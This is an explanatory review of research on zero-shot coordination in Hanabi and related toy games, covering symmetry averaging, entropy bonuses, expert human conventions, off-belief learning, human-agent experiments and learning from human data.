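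| Training method | Cross-play before averaging | Cross-play after averaging over ten symmetries | Games lost with zero points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 2.52 | 3.61 | 87% and 82% |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 | 39% and 33% |
| Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 | 31% and 25% |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 | 0.6% and 0.2% |

The gains for the first three methods are statistically clear, but the small gain for off-belief learning could be due to chance. Averaging would not change a fully equivariant agent, so the improvement for Other-Play means its agents had not completely learned the colour symmetry, even though they trained on all 120 permutations.

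In a separate test, agents that trained on random relabellings from the ten-member group and used averaging afterwards scored 16.08 in cross-play, only slightly better than Other-Play's 15.32. This comparison is less well controlled because the Other-Play agents used several network designs and the new agents used one.

Even after averaging, agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder lost more than four-fifths of their games with partners from other runs. Like Other-Play, averaging over colours leaves conventions about card positions in place. Averaging can also make play worse if an agent behaves very differently under each relabelling, because the average of many unrelated policies is close to random play. Muglich and colleagues warn that larger groups of relabellings increase this risk.

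### Rewarding randomness

The second method uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions, and needs no hand-written or learned list of symmetries. For actions with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Many training methods add a small entropy bonus, scaled by the entropy coefficient α, so that agents keep exploring.

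Forkel and colleagues prove that in any Dec-POMDP there is a finite threshold for α above which training always converges to the same policy, whatever its starting point, and that this policy is equivariant under every symmetry of the task. The argument has three steps:

1. If α is extremely large, the reward hardly matters, and training can only come to rest at the uniformly random policy.
2. As α decreases, this resting point moves away from uniform randomness, but for a while it remains the only one.
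3. Relabelling a resting point gives another resting point, because the task is the same under the new names. If there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged.

The theorem assumes that the policy stores a separate number for every action after every history, and that training follows exact gradients in infinitely small steps. Real programs use neural networks and noisy gradient estimates. Forkel and colleagues conjecture that the result still holds with noisy training if the policy stores separate numbers in this way.

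The form of the bonus matters too. The theorem's bonus makes each choice more random but does not reward agents for reaching situations where they can be more random later. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, another common objective, does reward this. Forkel and colleagues found a game in which that objective has two incompatible solutions however large α is. This could happen, for example, when two players can reach a room full of options only by choosing the same door. They gain entropy by agreeing on a door, and a larger α makes agreement more valuable.

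### The collision game again

We can calculate a threshold for the 3 by 3 collision game from the section on Other-Play. Two robots earn 2 if they swerve to the same side, −2 if they swerve to different sides, and 1 if either slows down. Let L, R and S be the probabilities that each robot swerves left, swerves right and slows down.

At a resting point, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected reward. Swerving left earns 2L − 2R + S, swerving right earns 2R − 2L + S, and slowing down earns 1. Dividing the first two probabilities gives

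L/R = exp(4(L − R)/α)

L = R always solves this equation. A solution that favours one side appears only when α is less than twice the total probability of swerving, 2(L + R). When α equals 2(L + R), S = 1/(1 + 2e^(−1/2)), or about 0.45, and L + R is about 0.55, so the threshold is about 1.10. This agrees with the threshold of between 1.0 and 1.2 that Forkel and colleagues found in their training runs.

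At α = 1.2, each robot slows down 44% of the time and swerves to each side 28% of the time. Two such robots earn only about 0.69 on average because they still collide occasionally. Forkel and colleagues correct this with greedification, which makes the agent always take its most probable action after training and choose evenly among exact ties. Both robots then always slow down and earn 1, the best result for an equivariant policy.

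### High entropy in Hanabi and Overcooked

Forkel and colleagues tested this recipe with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. In two-player Hanabi, with α = 0.05 and greedification, agents averaged 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play. A much more specialised method had achieved the best earlier cross-play score, 24.30. Chirra and colleagues report that plain IPPO agents average 24.53 in self-play but only 15.63 in cross-play, so the larger bonus removed almost all of the gap between self-play and cross-play while barely lowering the self-play score.

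Agents trained with different coefficients also worked well together, as long as the coefficients were high enough. With a network that separates public from private information, cross-play scores were 24.55 for three players, 24.30 for four, and 23.59 for five (with α = 0.08).

A high coefficient is not enough by itself, because cross-play also depends on how much training relies on a network's estimates of future reward. These estimates may happen to favour one of two equivalent options. When Forkel and colleagues lowered the setting that controls this reliance from 0.9 to 0.8, which increased the reliance, average cross-play at α = 0.05 fell from 24.48 to 16.18. When they raised it to 1, self-play and cross-play were both 14.96, which means the agents agreed completely on a much worse way to play.

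Forkel and colleagues also trained agents in the five standard kitchens of Overcooked, the forerunner of Overcooked V2. Raising the coefficient again narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play, and the cross-play scores of greedified agents could keep improving up to α = 0.50. Earlier work on the game had used at most 0.1, sometimes as little as 0.005, so some of the poor cross-play that researchers attributed to self-play may have come from routinely using a low coefficient.

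### When the shared policy is a poor one

In one of Forkel and colleagues' toy games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one, and he can also take 1 point instead of guessing. Players can score 10 with a private code such as "on means cat", but they score −10 if their partner uses the opposite code. High entropy training followed by greedification finds the best equivariant policy, which is to show the animal and earn 7.

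If showing the animal carries a penalty of 8 points, the best equivariant policy still earns 2, but no value of α leads to it because Bob acts randomly during training. At α = 8, for example, when Alice shows him the animal, he names it only about 71% of the time, so showing it is worth about 6.8 points before the penalty. That is enough to outweigh a penalty of 3, but not 8. Alice therefore learns to take the 1 point, and greedification cannot restore an action she has learned to avoid. Other-Play does find the better policy.

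In a second, simpler counterexample, two players choose among three options, and matching on them pays 3, 3 and 2. With a nearly random partner, the options are worth about 1, 1 and 0.67, so the agent learns to prefer the first two equally. After greedification, two such agents match half the time and earn 1.5 on average, although they could have earned 2 by always choosing the third option. The ten-lever game has the same structure, because the 0.9 lever is worth slightly less than the others when the partner pulls levers at random. Most players in Amsterdam used the symmetry to find the unique option. High entropy keeps agents from breaking the symmetry, but it does not lead them to use it in this way.

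In the card game Yokai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap between self-play and cross-play only by setting α so high that agents no longer learned to play effectively. Smaller increases help somewhat. Chirra and colleagues report that a higher coefficient raised IPPO's cross-play score from 1.6 to 4.1 in the version where Other-Play reached 4.8. IPPO's self-play score stayed at 7.5, so a large gap remained.

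### Agreement with people

Averaging guarantees that an agent respects the symmetries in the chosen group. Under the theorem's assumptions, high entropy guarantees that agents trained in the same way reach the same policy. Neither guarantees that an agent will coordinate well with people. When Chirra and colleagues paired high-entropy Hanabi agents with bots trained on human games, the average score was 11.64, compared with 24.43 when the agents played with each other. With the same bots, plain IPPO agents averaged 13.60 and off-belief agents averaged 19.70. The IPPO agents' scores varied more between runs. The high-entropy agents' scores with the bots hardly varied, as one would expect if they had all learned the same unfamiliar conventions.

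Averaging gives the designer more freedom to accommodate people, because the designer can omit from the group a symmetry that people reliably break. When two players try to name the same side of a coin, an agent that must treat heads and tails alike matches any partner half the time, while one that always says heads would have matched 86% of Schelling's respondents. Omitting the heads-tails swap from the group permits that policy, but the designer still needs evidence about people to choose heads over tails. Above the entropy threshold, the policy respects every symmetry in the task's description, so the designer would have to put the preference for heads into the description or the rewards.

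## What do the conventions of expert Hanabi players treat as equivalent?

Expert Hanabi players' written conventions can show which symmetries people break in the game. The H-Group, a community that plays on the website hanab.live, started in February 2016, according to its *About* page, and its members wrote their conventions down as the list grew. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, describes 25 levels of conventions, all of which are supposed to be "intuitive and easy to remember". These conventions treat the five colours alike but treat old and new cards very differently.

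### The main rules

Hanab.live shows each hand as a row of cards. A new card enters on the left and the others slide to the right, so in a hand of five, position 1 holds the newest card and position 5 the oldest. H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* sets out the rules that players use most:

- A player with nothing better to do discards their oldest unhinted card, which the group calls the chop.
- A hint carries a special message about only one card, even if it picks out several. If it picks out the chop, the message is about the chop. Otherwise it is about the leftmost newly hinted card.
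- A play hint promises that the card is playable. A save hint tells the player not to discard the chop. Players can save only a 5, a 2 with no visible second copy, or the last remaining copy of a card the team needs. They always save 5s and 2s by naming the rank.
- Under the Good Touch Principle, players hint only at cards the team will eventually play, so the holder can assume that every hinted card is useful.
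- If a play hint picks out a card that has to wait for another, somebody must hold the missing card. A player who has a hinted card that could be the missing one plays it, which is called a prompt. If nobody has such a card, a player plays their leftmost unhinted card, which is called a finesse.

### One red hint, step by step

In a hand adapted from H-Group's *Single Card Focus*, Alice gives Bob a red hint on the first turn of a three-player game, picking out positions 1, 2 and 5. Bob sees no red cards in the other hands.

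Literally, Bob learns that these three cards are red and the other two are not. Only a red 1 is playable, and three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so each of his red cards has a 30% chance of being playable. The conventions tell him much more:

1. The hint picks out his oldest card, so the message is about position 5.
2. Alice would have saved a red 5 by naming the rank 5, and a red 2 by naming the rank 2. Nobody has discarded a red card, so no other red card is the last of its kind. The hint therefore can't be a save hint.
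3. It must be a play hint, so position 5 is the red 1.
4. By the Good Touch Principle, positions 1 and 2 are also useful. They must be two different cards from the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, and Bob keeps them for later.

The literal hint allows 109 combinations of ranks for the three cards. The conventions leave 12.

A hint can even convey information to a player other than its recipient. In an example from H-Group's *The Finesse*, the red stack has reached 2 and Alice gives Cathy a red hint that picks out a red 4. Taken literally, the hint gives Bob no information about his own hand. But he can see that the red 4 isn't playable yet and that nobody has a hinted red 3, so he plays his leftmost unhinted card, trusting that it is the red 3. Cathy then works out that her card is the red 4 and plays it, so the team has played two cards for one hint token.

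### Colours

If Alice had named blue instead of red in either example, every step would work the same way. No rule on the H-Group's cheat sheet refers to a particular colour. Colours matter only because cards can share a colour and each colour has its own stack. Permuting the colours therefore leaves the conventions unchanged, and an agent trained with Other-Play on all 120 permutations could in principle learn them.

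People can also invent conventions that break the colour symmetry. friendly-alpaca3 (2025) proposed one in *List of other conventions sets used online*, on the forum of the board game website Board Game Arena. The site shows the stacks in the order red, yellow, green, blue, white, so these colours stand for card positions 1 to 5. A red hint to the next player means "play your leftmost card", whatever its colour. The five colours could be matched to the five positions in 120 ways, and only the screen layout singles out this one. friendly-alpaca3 wanted a system that beginners could learn in about five minutes, but another player replied that it was "extremely ineffective".

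### Card order

Whether the H-Group breaks a symmetry by treating old and new cards differently depends on how one describes the hand.

If the description names cards by position, as on hanab.live, relabelling the positions is a symmetry only if cards still move the same way under the new names. New cards always enter at position 1, so position 1 has to keep its name. When the player draws again, the card in position 1 usually moves to position 2, so position 2 has to keep its name too, and the same argument applies to the rest. No rearrangement of positions is a symmetry, so a rule about the oldest card doesn't break any symmetry between positions.

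Suppose instead that each card gets a permanent number when it enters the hand. Swapping the numbers of two starting cards leaves the rules unchanged, though a card drawn on the fourth turn still differs from the starting cards because nobody could play it or hint at it on the first turn. Under this description, treating one starting card as the default discard does break a symmetry, and so does Bob's reading of the red hint.

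With physical cards, players have to create the order themselves. In *Hanabi*, a guide on the Board Game Arena forum, beroberokun tells them to slide their cards to the right and add each new one on the left, as the websites do automatically.

Card order can also be evidence about a card. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi* says that a card held for a long time without a hint is probably useless, because teammates have had many chances to save it. Another version of *Tips hanabi* similarly says that when a hint picks out both a newly drawn card and older ones, the new card is probably the playable one, since teammates could have hinted at an older playable card earlier. Neither argument works on the first turn, when all the cards are equally old, and the guide says that personal preference starts to matter then.

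### A rival system

Experts have also built good systems that use card order in other ways. *Intro to Referential Sieve* explains a two-player system that a player called timotree invented in August 2021. Players discard their newest card by default, not their oldest. A hint usually refers to a neighbour of the hinted card. A colour hint means that the player should play the card to the left of the hinted one, and a rank hint means that they should discard the card to its right.

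In the guide's example, Bob holds, from left to right, a blue 1, red 3, yellow 2, green 4 and yellow 2. Alice gives him a red hint, which marks only the red 3, and Bob plays the blue 1 to its left. An H-Group player would take the same hint to mean that the marked card was the red 1, and would lose a life by playing the red 3.

Neither reading depends on which colour Alice names, so Other-Play with colour permutations would not rule out either one, just as it did not rule out the "play your fifth card" convention. A partner has to know which system is in use.

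*Referential Sieve and H-group*, by the player sodiumdebt, compares the two systems and describes them as the most common for two players. Discarding the oldest card gives teammates more time to save important cards. Discarding the newest protects the starting hand, which helps because newly drawn cards are much more likely to be useless than the starting cards once the team has played the 1s it needs. This is probably because the deck still contains spare 1s, while players have already removed most of the 1s from their starting hands. So card order matters for good strategic reasons, but they don't all favour the same discard rule.

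The two systems also differ in how they use colour and rank hints. Swapping colours with ranks is not a symmetry of the game, but the rules don't determine what each type of hint should mean. In the H-Group system, players can use either type to tell someone to play a card. In Referential Sieve, colour hints signal plays and rank hints usually signal discards.

A hint that points to a neighbouring card can give literal information about one card and an instruction about another. The H-Group's hints are more direct, so players more often know exactly which card they are about to play, which helps them avoid playing duplicates.

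It is hard to say which system is stronger. sodiumdebt thinks it is impossible to prove objectively that a convention is strong. The Referential Sieve guide says that players can usually get a perfect score with just the basic rules. In a comment on Chen's post, one player reports that the best players won about 80–83% of some 200 games with a modified set of H-Group conventions. Neither report comes from a controlled comparison, but both systems are good enough that skilled players choose to use them.

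### Which choices were forced?

A newer two-player system, *Turbo v2*, combines features of the H-Group system and Referential Sieve. Its default discard is the oldest unprotected card, as in the H-Group system, but its hints refer to neighbouring cards, as in Referential Sieve. A rank hint usually means that the player should discard the card to the left, whereas in Referential Sieve it is the card to the right. As of January 2026, its author considered it the strongest two-player system that people could realistically use.

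In *Reactor*, a three-player system, a player can use one hint to instruct both of the others through arithmetic. Suppose Alice gives Cathy a colour hint, and the card it refers to has three unhinted cards to its right, so the hint has the value 3. Bob sees that Cathy's playable card has one card to its left. He subtracts 1 from 3 and plays the card in his own hand that has two cards to its left. Cathy sees which card he played, subtracts 2 from 3, and finds her own playable card. If a result is negative, the players add 5. The code uses card positions and the type of hint, but gives no particular colour a special meaning.

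Players don't always want the most powerful conventions. Will, a player who has developed a Hanabi bot, writes in the blog post *Hanabi* that even people who use conventions tend to frown on "hat-guessing", a particularly strong system based on similar arithmetic, because they think it reduces the game to mathematics.

The order in which players play several 1s is closer to pure agreement. If a rank hint on the first turn picks out three 1s, the Good Touch Principle implies that they have different colours and are all playable, so the team can play them in any order. H-Group's *Part 1* says to play them from oldest to newest, although players otherwise start with the leftmost card. Referential Sieve players normally play them from left to right. *hanabi*, a collection of agreements between players, lists one pair that uses the H-Group's order and another with no agreement about 1s in the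 starting hand.

Once players share an order, they can send a message by departing from it. In the H-Group system, a player who skips one of the 1s tells the next player not to discard their chop.

The table sorts the main conventions by what they depend on:

| Convention | What it depends on | Same after a colour permutation? | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint only at useful cards | Which cards can still score | Yes | All the rival systems above keep it |
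| Discard the oldest unhinted card | Card order | Yes | Discard the newest |
| Play the leftmost unhinted card in a finesse | Card order and the state of the stacks | Yes | Find the card by counting positions |
| Save 5s and 2s by naming the rank | The difference between colour and rank | Yes | Use rank hints for discards |
| Play the starting 1s from oldest to newest | Pure agreement | Yes | Newest to oldest, or no fixed order |
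| Use colours to stand for positions | The order of colours on the screen | No | Any of 119 other pairings |

The Good Touch Principle is the convention most likely to follow from the game itself, since hint tokens are scarce and useless cards don't score. Several systems share it, but this is only modest extra evidence because their inventors knew one another's work.

### Do casual players follow the same rules?

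The H-Group doesn't expect newcomers to know its conventions. Its introduction, *The Beginner's Guide*, takes about an hour to read and compares players without it to people trying to find each other in a dark room. Some players don't want to learn conventions. Will reports that many consider it cheating to agree on them before a game, although they accept habits that develop during play.

Chen's account of learning the game at a summer camp suggests which habits come easily. The players there already played cards from left to right and used a rough form of the finesse. But they took a hint as a signal to play every card it picked out, and they rarely got a perfect score. This is one person's memory of one group, so it cannot show how common those habits are.

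Players on Board Game Arena share only some of the H-Group's rules, such as discarding the oldest unhinted card (the chop). In *Chop focus or no*, Malo77 says that the usual convention there, in games with three or more players, is to play the leftmost hinted card even if the hint also includes the chop, unless the hint is saving a unique card. Another player replied that the right reading can depend on the situation. Even experts who use the same system differ, and *Team Agreements in 2p Ref Sieve* records separate agreements for different pairs of Referential Sieve players.

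The H-Group's rules are therefore good evidence of what people can learn and agree on, but weaker evidence of what a stranger will assume. Under the H-Group's conventions, Bob responds to Alice's red hint by playing position 5. Under the convention Malo77 describes, he would play position 1. At Chen's camp, he would have started with position 1 and then tried to play the other two red cards.

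## How well do agents trained without human data play with people?

An agent that has never seen a human game cannot reliably predict which of these readings of a red hint its partner will use. Researchers have still paired such agents with people, and how well the agents play depends on which conventions their training method removes.

### The 2020 test of Other-Play

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot, knowing nothing about either. The Other-Play bot had the best cross-play score of the agents trained with Other-Play and the auxiliary task. They also used cross-play scores to choose the self-play bot, which came from earlier work. Two different people played each deck, one with each bot, so a lucky deal favoured neither bot.

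| | Other-Play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Standard error of the average | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| Games lost on lives | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which it scored higher | 15 | 3 |

The bots tied on the other two decks. If they had been equally good, each would have had about a 0.4% chance of winning at least 15 of the 18 untied decks. Teams that ran out of lives kept their points, which raised the averages. Under the published rules, nine of the 20 games with the Other-Play bot and 17 of the 20 with the self-play bot would have scored zero.

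This is good evidence that one bot was a better partner than the other for casual players meeting it for the first time. It is weaker evidence about the training methods, because there was only one agent per method, and agents trained with Other-Play can differ a lot from one another. The two bots' training set-ups also differed in other ways, so Other-Play may not explain the whole gap.

Cross-play was a poor predictor of play with people. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random starting point, but it lost most of its games with the club members.

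The test did not include pairs of people for comparison. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for human pairs on hanab.live, and Hu and colleagues mention a hand-written bot that averaged about 15 with people. Those scores came from different players and decks. An average of 15.75, with a standard error of 1.23, is also not clearly different from either figure.

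### Reading past moves as if someone else had made them

In self-play, a hint can come to mean almost anything. If Alice happens to hint red when Bob's newest card is playable, Bob learns to play that card, which gives Alice a reason to keep hinting red. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) prevents this by using one policy to interpret past actions and another to predict future ones.

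The first is a fixed base policy, π₀. At each turn, the agent works out which situations it could be in, and how likely each one is, as if everyone had followed π₀ so far. The second is the policy under training, π₁, which the agent assumes everyone will follow from now on. The value of an action a after history τ is therefore

Q(a | τ) = average reward from taking a now and following π₁ afterwards, over the situations that π₀ makes likely after τ

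and π₁ chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | τ)/T), where T is a small positive number.

The simplest base policy acts at random. A random player is as likely to hint green when the green card is useless as when it is playable, so Bob learns only that the card is green. Hu and colleagues call this grounded information. Alice can still use the hint deliberately, because she expects Bob to make good use of knowing the color.

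The method has only one solution for a given π₀ and T. On the last turn of the game, the value of each action depends only on the agent's beliefs, which π₀ determines, so π₁ is fixed there. That fixes the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start. Designers who use the same π₀ and T will therefore in principle arrive at the same policy without listing any symmetries. If π₀ treats the five colours alike, π₁ must too, because otherwise swapping colours would produce a second solution.

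Hanabi has too many possible histories for this calculation, so the program approximates it:

1. Record many games played by the base policy, and train a network to guess a player's hidden cards from what that player has seen.
2. When it is the agent's turn in a training game, draw a possible hand from this network.
3. Put that hand into a copy of the game, carry out the agent's action there, and let the partner reply using the current version of π₁.
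4. Use the rewards in the copy, plus an estimate of later rewards, to update the value of the action. Meanwhile, the real game continues with the real cards.

After training, the new policy can serve as the base policy for another round. If the first base policy is random, the first round produces a level-1 agent. The second round produces a level-2 agent, which interprets past moves as if a level-1 agent had made them. A level-1 agent tends to share useful facts, so a level-2 agent can infer that a hinted card is probably useful. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, it can infer that the partner has seen a reason not to make it. Hu and colleagues prove that each level scores at least as high in self-play as the one before, apart from a possible loss that approaches zero as T does.

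These levels differ from those in level-k theory, where a level-1 player expects the partner to keep playing like a level-0 player. An off-belief agent interprets past moves as if they were random but expects competent play in the future.

### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the original cat-and-dog game, which Forkel and colleagues adapted. Alice sees a cat or a dog with equal probability. She can end the game and take 1 point, lose 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or set a light, which loses no points but has no agreed meaning. Unless she ends the game, Bob then either takes half a point or guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong.

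Self-play agents in each training run settled on their own code for the light, so agents paired across runs scored 10 about half the time and −10 the rest, averaging about zero.

A level-1 off-belief agent with a random base policy reasons as follows:

1. Bob sees the light on. A random Alice would have turned it on equally often for a cat and for a dog, so a guess is worth 0 on average. He takes the half point.
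2. If the wall is gone, Bob can see the animal, so he names it and earns 10.
3. Alice expects Bob to act this way. Using the light is worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the wall.

All ten of Hu and colleagues' off-belief agents learned this, and they scored 5 both with themselves and with each other. An Alice who follows level-k theory expects Bob to guess at random even when he can see the animal, so she sees no benefit in removing the wall and takes the 1 point. At higher levels, the level-k agents adopted private light codes and never learned to remove the wall.

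The same calculation solves the version of the game where high-entropy training failed, in which showing Bob the animal deducts 8 points. An Alice trained with off-belief learning expects Bob to use what he sees and earn the full 10 points, so she shows him the animal for a net reward of 2.

Hu and colleagues' off-belief agents also began to differ between runs at higher levels. A level-1 Alice hardly ever touches the light, so agents at the next level have very little experience from which to learn that the light is meaningless, and small errors grow.

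### Off-belief agents in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues had no human players in this study. They used Clone Bot, a human proxy (an agent trained on human games to stand in for a person), which had learned to imitate games from Board Game Arena. These are the average scores in two-player games:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
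| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Level-k reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 score in self-play shows how well a team can do using only literal information. Level-1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They played another 28% knowing only the rank, usually because a card of that rank was safe whatever its colour. Higher-level agents scored about three points more by drawing inferences from their partner's choices.

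Level 1 did slightly worse than Other-Play in cross-play but five points better with Clone Bot. Even the level-k agents, which had much lower cross-play scores, were better partners for Clone Bot than the Other-Play agents. Other-Play's 8.55 can't be compared with the 15.75 from the club because the agents were different and lost games now counted as zero.

A further test suggests that mismatched conventions were the problem. Other-Play agents consistently used rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. Hu and colleagues trained another partner to prefer colour hints by rewarding it for them early in training. Other-Play agents averaged 22.81 with a rank-hinting Other-Play agent but only 4.05 with the colour-hinting partner. Other-Play cannot prevent this mismatch, since swapping colours with ranks is not a symmetry of Hanabi. Level-4 off-belief agents averaged 14.46 with the rank-hinting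 partner and 21.78 with the colour-hinting one, so they also had a preference, but it lowered their scores much less.

With three players, the best off-belief score with Clone Bot was 14.09, at level 2, compared with 12.18 for Other-Play. Extra levels of reasoning therefore don't always bring an agent closer to people. Hu and colleagues took their results as confirmation that progress in zero-shot coordination carries over to people, but Clone Bot only imitates recorded games and cannot learn from its partner or get annoyed with it, as a person can.

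### What people thought of their teammates

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) recorded people's scores and asked for their opinions. They paired 29 adults with the Other-Play agent and with SmartBot, a hand-written program that averages 23 points in self-play. After a practice game, each person played three games with one bot and three with the other. Nobody knew which bot was which, and the order varied between participants. Siu and colleagues expected the Other-Play agent to score higher and be more popular because its training, unlike SmartBot's rules, was meant for unfamiliar partners.

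The difference in score between the bots was not significant (p = 0.71). This doesn't establish that the bots were equally good, because the sample was small and, unlike in 2020, the decks were not matched. Scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first, which suggests that people adapted as they played.

The ratings were much less balanced. At the end, participants compared the two bots on eight questions and favoured SmartBot on seven of them:

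- which they preferred to play with
- which they trusted more
- which was more reliable
- which they understood better
- which understood them better
- which was the better player
- which had the better grasp of the game

Mental workload was the only measure that showed no clear difference. Some participants found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. After the agent ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

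Answers to the survey after each game were more mixed. Responses to the statement "I do not trust the agent" did not differ between the bots, so the evidence on trust comes from the direct comparison. Teamwork ratings did differ, depending on participants' experience. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the Other-Play agent's teamwork much lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

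Three participants scored highly with the Other-Play agent, reaching 24 points in a game, but all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

Siu and colleagues suggest that experts play by recognising familiar situations, which they cannot do with an unpredictable partner. They also point out that Other-Play prepares an agent for partners trained with the same aim, whereas Hanabi players usually agree on conventions beforehand and discuss their games afterwards. SmartBot also used no data from human games, but a person wrote its rules. The two bots differed in so many ways that the experiment cannot show which of SmartBot's behaviours people liked.

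Siu, Peña and colleagues looked for measurable properties of an agent that make people like it more or less as a teammate (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025). They ran a larger Hanabi experiment with 241 people and compared the participants' preferences with measurements of the agents based on task performance, information theory and game theory. These measurements can be made without human players.

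### Why literal meanings suit people

Treating colours alike rules out codes that people hardly ever use, but an agent that does this can still disagree with its partner about everything else a hint might mean. A level-1 off-belief agent would never adopt the "play your fifth card" convention that survived Other-Play, because it interprets a colour hint as if a random player had given it.

Anyone who knows the rules can use the information that remains. A person who hints that a card is red can rely on the agent to remember it, and loses little by taking the agent's own hints literally. The higher levels add inferences that follow from sensible play, such as that a hinted card is probably useful. This inference is close to the Good Touch Principle, the convention that the rival expert systems share.

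### What off-belief learning gives up

Caution hurts when the partner's hint did carry an extra meaning. In the H-Group example, Alice's red hint tells Bob to play his oldest card. A level-1 agent in his place could infer only that each of the three red cards had a 30% chance of being playable, so it would wait for another hint. A level-2 agent could infer that the cards were probably useful, but it would have little reason on the first turn to single out the oldest.

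Similarly, Hu and colleagues observe that people discard as predictably as possible, and that off-belief learning does not capture this. If everyone knows that Bob will discard his oldest unhinted card, his teammates know which card to save.

The method also discards conventions that form during play. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent cannot learn what its partner means from past moves if it attributes those moves to a random policy. They call the result under-coordination, though they consider it a lesser fault than relying on a convention the partner doesn't share. People form conventions during a game, and the rising scores in the 2021 experiment suggest that they also adjust to a bot.

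Off-belief learning requires players to move one at a time. In the pure coordination games that economists give to people, both players choose at once, so there are no past moves to reinterpret and the method becomes ordinary self-play. Hu and colleagues solve this by letting one player choose first and hiding the choice from the other. In the ten-lever game, with a random base policy and a very small T, the second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, and so picks evenly among the nine levers worth 1. The first player foresees this and does the same. They earn 1/9 on average, compared with 0.9 for Other-Play agents.

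For the same reason, an off-belief agent with a random base policy would choose heads and tails equally often and match a person half the time. If the base policy π₀ instead chose heads 86% of the time, as Schelling's respondents did, the second player would expect heads and choose it, and the first player would follow. Setting π₀ this way requires data on what people choose.

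## How does human data steer an agent to the conventions people use?

A self-play agent can learn to drive on the left or on the right equally well. To join existing traffic, it also needs to know which side the other drivers use, which it may be able to learn from a handful of observations. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, proposed training an agent with copies of itself while also showing it a few recorded actions from the group it will join.

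### A few observations can select a convention

In observationally augmented self-play, the agent maximises

expected reward + λ Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a. The second term rises as the policy π gives the recorded actions more probability, and λ sets how much this matters.

A slight influence from human data can be enough because self-play amplifies early differences. In the game with ten identical levers, if the recordings make both copies slightly more likely to choose lever 7, they will probably settle on it.

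A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, in a simplified learning process, starting from the recorded actions never shrinks the recorded convention's basin and, for some recordings, enlarges it. The proof assumes that when one player moves closer to a convention, the partner's best reply never moves further from it.

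They tested the method in three games, using trained agents as the existing group:

- **Traffic:** Ten agents drove around a grid and lost points for collisions. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Twenty observations, two per agent, were enough to steer a new agent to the group's side.
- **Language:** A speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give the landmarks different symbols, and agents from separate runs did not understand each other. A fairly small number of observations let a new agent join an existing pair's language.
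- **Stag Hunt:** Two agents could each collect plants for 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Ordinary self-play never learned to hunt, because a lone hunter earns nothing. After observing hunters, new agents often did learn, and they outscored pairs trained by self-play alone.

Agents that only imitated the same recordings did badly, except for the speaker, which had just three situations to learn. The agents learned how to play from the reward, and the recordings mainly determined which convention they used.

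The method assumes that the group already follows one stable convention, which is not true of Hanabi players in general.

### Copying people's moves

With more data, a designer can use behavioural cloning, which means training a network to predict a person's next move and then having it play the moves it predicts. Training minimises −Σ log π(a | τ), where π(a | τ) is the probability the network gives to the move a that a person made after history τ.

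In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to imitate players in about 236,000 two-player Hanabi games from Board Game Arena. In games it had not seen, the model's most probable move matched the player's move 63.6% of the time. People averaged 15.88 points in the recorded games, but two copies of the model playing together averaged 8.81 when they drew each move from the predicted probabilities. They sometimes drew very unlikely moves, and they had also learned to imitate people's mistakes. When they always took the most probable move, they averaged 19.72.

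Clones are least reliable in unfamiliar positions. One odd move can lead to a position that people rarely reach, where the clone predicts the next move less accurately, so errors build up. The three-player clones that Dizdarević and colleagues trained on hanab.live games scored zero in 71% of games with copies of themselves, although the people in those hanab.live games averaged 22.94. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) had a similar problem with cloned Overcooked players in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The clones sometimes kept walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that made a stuck clone move at random.

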